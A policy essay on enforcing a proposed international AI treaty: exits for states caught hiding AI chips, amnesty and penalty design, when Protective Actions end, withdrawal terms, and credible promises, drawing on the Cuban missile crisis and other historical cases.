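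Assurances aren't always necessary. Iran secretly cut back its weapons research in 2003, after the United States invaded Iraq, although nobody had promised it anything. Kydd and McManus (2017), in *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, conclude from a model that threats are widely useful but that assurances are needed only when war would follow without them. An accused state needs a formal promise when bombers are on alert, but probably not when the dispute is over a late entry in the chip register.

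### Humiliation at home

Leaders can lose support at home when they back down. Political scientists call this an audience cost, and they disagree about how large it is. Michael Tomz found in survey experiments published in 2007 that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened force and then backed down than of one who had stayed out. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard replied in *The Cost of Empty Threats* (2011) that real leaders seldom make threats so clear that they can't back out of them, and that voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it is consistent. Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser found in 2012 that democracies' threats succeeded no more often than other states' threats, though they should succeed more often if voters reliably punish bluffing.

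An accused government has usually denied a violation rather than made a threat, and each public denial probably makes an admission harder. But the way a government explains a retreat can make it easier. In *Can China Back Down?* (2018), Kai Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston found that Chinese respondents were more willing to accept a retreat in an island dispute if their leaders cited the damage war would do to economic development, or turned to the United Nations for mediation. A treaty body that asked both sides to pause could give Beijing a similar explanation.

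Leaders may also gamble to avoid a certain loss. In an experiment published in 1979 by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 80 per cent of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80 per cent chance of gaining 4,000. When the same amounts were losses, 92 per cent preferred an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble was worse on average. A government that must surrender its chips or risk a war may choose the risk for the same reason. Cebul and colleagues cite research suggesting that political elites are less prone than the public to gamble this way, so the effect may be weaker in a real crisis. An accuser can still reduce the temptation to gamble by letting the accused keep something.

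### How the Cuban missile crisis ended

On 22 October 1962 Kennedy revealed that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and demanded their removal. He put pressure on Moscow by blockading the island and preparing to invade. On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly asked the United States to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey as well. Kennedy accepted the private offer in writing and did not mention the Jupiters. That evening his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would also remove the Jupiters within a few months, as long as Moscow kept this secret, and that he wanted an answer the next day. On 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

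The pledge let Khrushchev say in public that he had sent the missiles to protect Cuba and had now protected it. The trade gave him a military gain that he couldn't mention. Keeping it secret spared Kennedy the charge of selling out an ally, and Kennedy's officials refused to acknowledge the trade for twenty-five years.

Pauly argues that the pledge mattered more than the trade. Research in Russian archives found that Khrushchev was preparing to accept Kennedy's letter, which contained the pledge but not the trade. Pauly acknowledges that this is a minority view. Even if it is right, the pledge was valuable only because Khrushchev took the threat of invasion seriously.

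Fidel Castro refused to admit UN inspectors, so Soviet crews uncovered the missiles on the decks of their ships for the Americans to count. A state that refused to admit inspectors might likewise agree to bring its chips outside to be counted. The secrecy meant that Khrushchev could not show what he had won, and the colleagues who removed him in 1964 counted Cuba among his failures. Beijing would probably want at least one concession it could announce.

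### Exits for a state with hidden chips

An accused state could back down most easily if it were warned privately. Under the MIRI draft, a complaint goes to the Executive Council as well as to the accused, so a private warning would have to come before it. If Washington showed Beijing its evidence this way, Beijing could close the suspect building without ever having denied that it existed. Sharing evidence also reassures the accused that a confession will reveal little new. In 2003 American and British officials showed Libya what they had learned from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and Muammar Qaddafi gave up his nuclear programme that December. Eight years later the two countries helped to overthrow him, which makes it harder for an accused state today to believe that it will be safe if it backs down.

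Private notice has drawbacks. Saddam Hussein's concessions in the 1990s tended to match what he thought the inspectors already knew, so an accused state that is shown all the evidence may concede only what that evidence shows. A warning also gives the accused time to move chips or copy a model. To limit this, the accuser could watch the site before giving notice and allow only three days for a reply. In three days, the chips in western China, running at half speed, would do about two thirds of the computation that the draft permits for one training run.

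The government could also blame somebody else. Roberts found few violators that returned to compliance without a change of regime, perhaps partly because new leaders can blame old ones. Leaders who stay in office could blame a company or an agency instead. The MIRI draft would require each state to penalise domestic organisations that do forbidden research, so Beijing, for example, could announce that a firm had broken Chinese law, prosecute its managers and hand over the chips. This account might be true, but accusers wouldn't have to believe it as long as they got the chips. If the excuse always worked, however, states would learn to cheat through companies, so a treaty should probably allow it only once.

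An amnesty for late declarations could reveal violations that nobody has found. Some chips would miss the MIRI draft's 120-day deadline because a ministry forgot about them or a general hid them. If declaring them late brought the same penalty as getting caught, an official who discovered them would have good reason to keep quiet. In 1993 the US Justice Department began to guarantee immunity to the first company that confessed to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation started. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. Cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. A government with a hidden site has no such partner, but one of its employees might report the site, and the draft would offer whistleblowers protection and asylum.

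Confessing can also backfire. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian of Iraq's nuclear programme, describes a "cheater's dilemma", in which a state that admits one secret convinces others that it is hiding more. An amnesty would have to promise that confessing would not itself lead to sanctions, although it would surely lead to more inspections.

Once a state starts to comply, its penalties can shrink as it hands over chips. Suppose Beijing has hidden 5,000 chips and Washington has suspended licences for 750,000. Washington could restore licences for 150,000 chips each time inspectors receive 1,000 hidden ones, so that neither side risks much at each step. But Beijing could then keep the last 1,000 hidden chips, which could perform 10^24 FLOP in 23 days, and still recover four fifths of its licences. It would be safer for Washington to restore licences for 50,000 chips after each of the first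 four batches and for the remaining 550,000 after the last.

### Do easy exits make cheating cheap?

A state might cheat if it knew that, when caught, it would only have to hand back the chips. Suppose cheating would gain it 100, the other parties have a 50% chance of catching it in time, and being caught removes the gain. The penalty at which cheating breaks even is then 100. The table compares three ways of treating a cheating state that backs down.

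| Exit | Loss if the cheat gives way | Loss if it refuses | Average value of cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150 | 150 | −25 |
| Free | 0 | 150 | +50 |
| Priced | 110 | 150 | −5 |

With no exit, cheating isn't worthwhile, but a state that cheats anyway has no reason to stop once exposed. An exit with no penalty gives it a reason to stop but makes cheating worthwhile from the start. An exit with a penalty of 110 avoids both problems because 110 is more than the break-even penalty and less than the penalty for refusing the exit. If the chance of detection fell to 20 per cent, though, the exit penalty would have to exceed 400. The penalty for refusing would have to be higher still, and might be high enough to start a war, so exits can't make up for poor inspection.

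The penalty for confessing under an amnesty is harder to set. A state that would lose nearly as much by confessing as by getting caught will wait and hope to avoid detection. A permanent amnesty with no penalty also invites abuse. Suppose half of the cheaters that inspectors are about to catch get some warning and confess first, while the rest get the exit that carries a penalty. The average value of cheating then rises from −5 to +22.5. The parties could limit the abuse by always confiscating the chips, by closing the amnesty for any site that inspectors had begun to investigate, or by offering it only in the treaty's first year.

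An exit that encourages some cheating may still be worthwhile if it prevents enough wars. In the earlier worked example, the heavy penalty led to an expected loss of 9.5, mostly from war. If an exit halved the chance that enforcement led to war but raised the chance of cheating from 5 per cent to 6, the loss would fall to 6.6. If the chance of cheating instead doubled to 10 per cent, the loss would rise to 10. Nobody knows which increase in cheating is more realistic for an AI treaty.

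### When would a Protective Action end?

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, an attacker must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ceased or the target gives up its chips. It must also stop if it decides for itself that the threat is over, and it may not use the attack to change the regime. The ban on regime change matters because leaders who expect to lose power anyway have little reason to give up their chips.

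The article doesn't specify who certifies on the coalition's behalf. If the Executive Council does, a founder carrying out the attack could veto the certificate and continue attacking. An innocent state would have no hidden chips to surrender, but would still need a certificate that it had stopped work it never began. A finding that no violation occurred should therefore also end the action.

Sanctions are a larger gap, because a state is much more likely to face them than an attack, and neither Article XII nor the draft's article on disputes specifies when they must end. The conditions for stopping matter most for blockades, repeated raids and ongoing cyberattacks, since a single missile strike is over before anyone can certify anything. They also depend on orders arriving in time. In 1940 a German commander threatened to bomb Rotterdam unless it surrendered. As Pauly recounts, his order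 to call off the raid reached the air base too late, and the bombers hit the city anyway.

### Leaving with the chips

Some governments may want to leave the treaty rather than cheat on it. Article XV lets a state withdraw if "extraordinary events" endanger its supreme interests. The state must give twelve months' notice, and during that time it must send its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster above the 16-chip limit to places under Council-approved control, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, it can still face Protective Actions if it tries to build ASI. Scher and colleagues accept that a departing state gives up its right to AI infrastructure.

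A state has no lawful way to leave with its chips. The drafters have a strong reason for this, since a state that kept its chips could start a breakout as soon as the inspectors left. But the rule makes lawful withdrawal unattractive to a government that has already decided to leave. It would have to give up its chips over a year while its rivals kept their monitored chips, and it would get no firm promise of safety in return, only an acknowledgement that its cooperation helps the others avoid using force. A state that valued its chips at 100 and expected to lose 80 by breaking out would break out, and a state that foresaw this problem might never join.

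The other parties could make withdrawal less painful by buying the chips. At 2025 prices, a million H100s would cost them about $31 billion. The United States set a precedent between 1993 and 2013, when it bought 500 tonnes of Russian weapons uranium as reactor fuel for about $17 billion. Or the parties could let a dissatisfied state suspend some of its obligations for a fixed period while its chips stayed under inspection. Neither offer would satisfy a government that wanted to leave to build ASI, but either might keep a government with a narrower complaint in the treaty.

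### Can a powerful accuser make its promises believable?

These exits work only if the accused believes that the accuser will keep its word once the chips are gone. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest examine a harder version of this problem by asking how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival, even if very powerful AI let it do so easily.

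They expect the usual methods to work poorly. A president who breaks a public promise may suffer for it, but American voters might not mind a broken promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power might not care what other governments think. Spending money to show good faith proves little, because an aggressive government would also spend it to keep its rivals quiet until it was ready. Even a sincere promise may not last, because leaders and their aims change.

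Patell and Guest see more promise in hostages that a state would lose if it broke its word. Money makes a poor hostage, because AI might make the state so rich that the sum no longer mattered, and the state could attack the day after getting the money back. They prefer chips, which could stay abroad indefinitely. An accused state might accept a similar arrangement for the chips it surrendered. If the chips went to a neutral country and the accused state could still use them remotely for permitted work, it would lose less and its accuser would gain nothing. Patell and Guest point out that a powerful state might still take its chips back by force.

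Promises are more useful when the other side is unsure how much danger it is in. Suppose China's leaders would go to war if they saw more than a 4 per cent chance that the United States would use AI to destroy their state. If they were certain that such AI was possible and that the United States would get it first, and saw a 20 per cent chance that it would then use it, a promise that halved that chance would leave the danger at 10 per cent, still high enough for war. If they thought such AI only 50 per cent likely to be possible, and the United States only 50 per cent likely to get it first if it was, the danger would start at 5 per cent and the same promise would reduce it to 2.5 per cent, which is below the threshold. Inspections that showed the United States keeping to the treaty's limits would make it seem less likely to get such AI first, so a modest promise might be enough.
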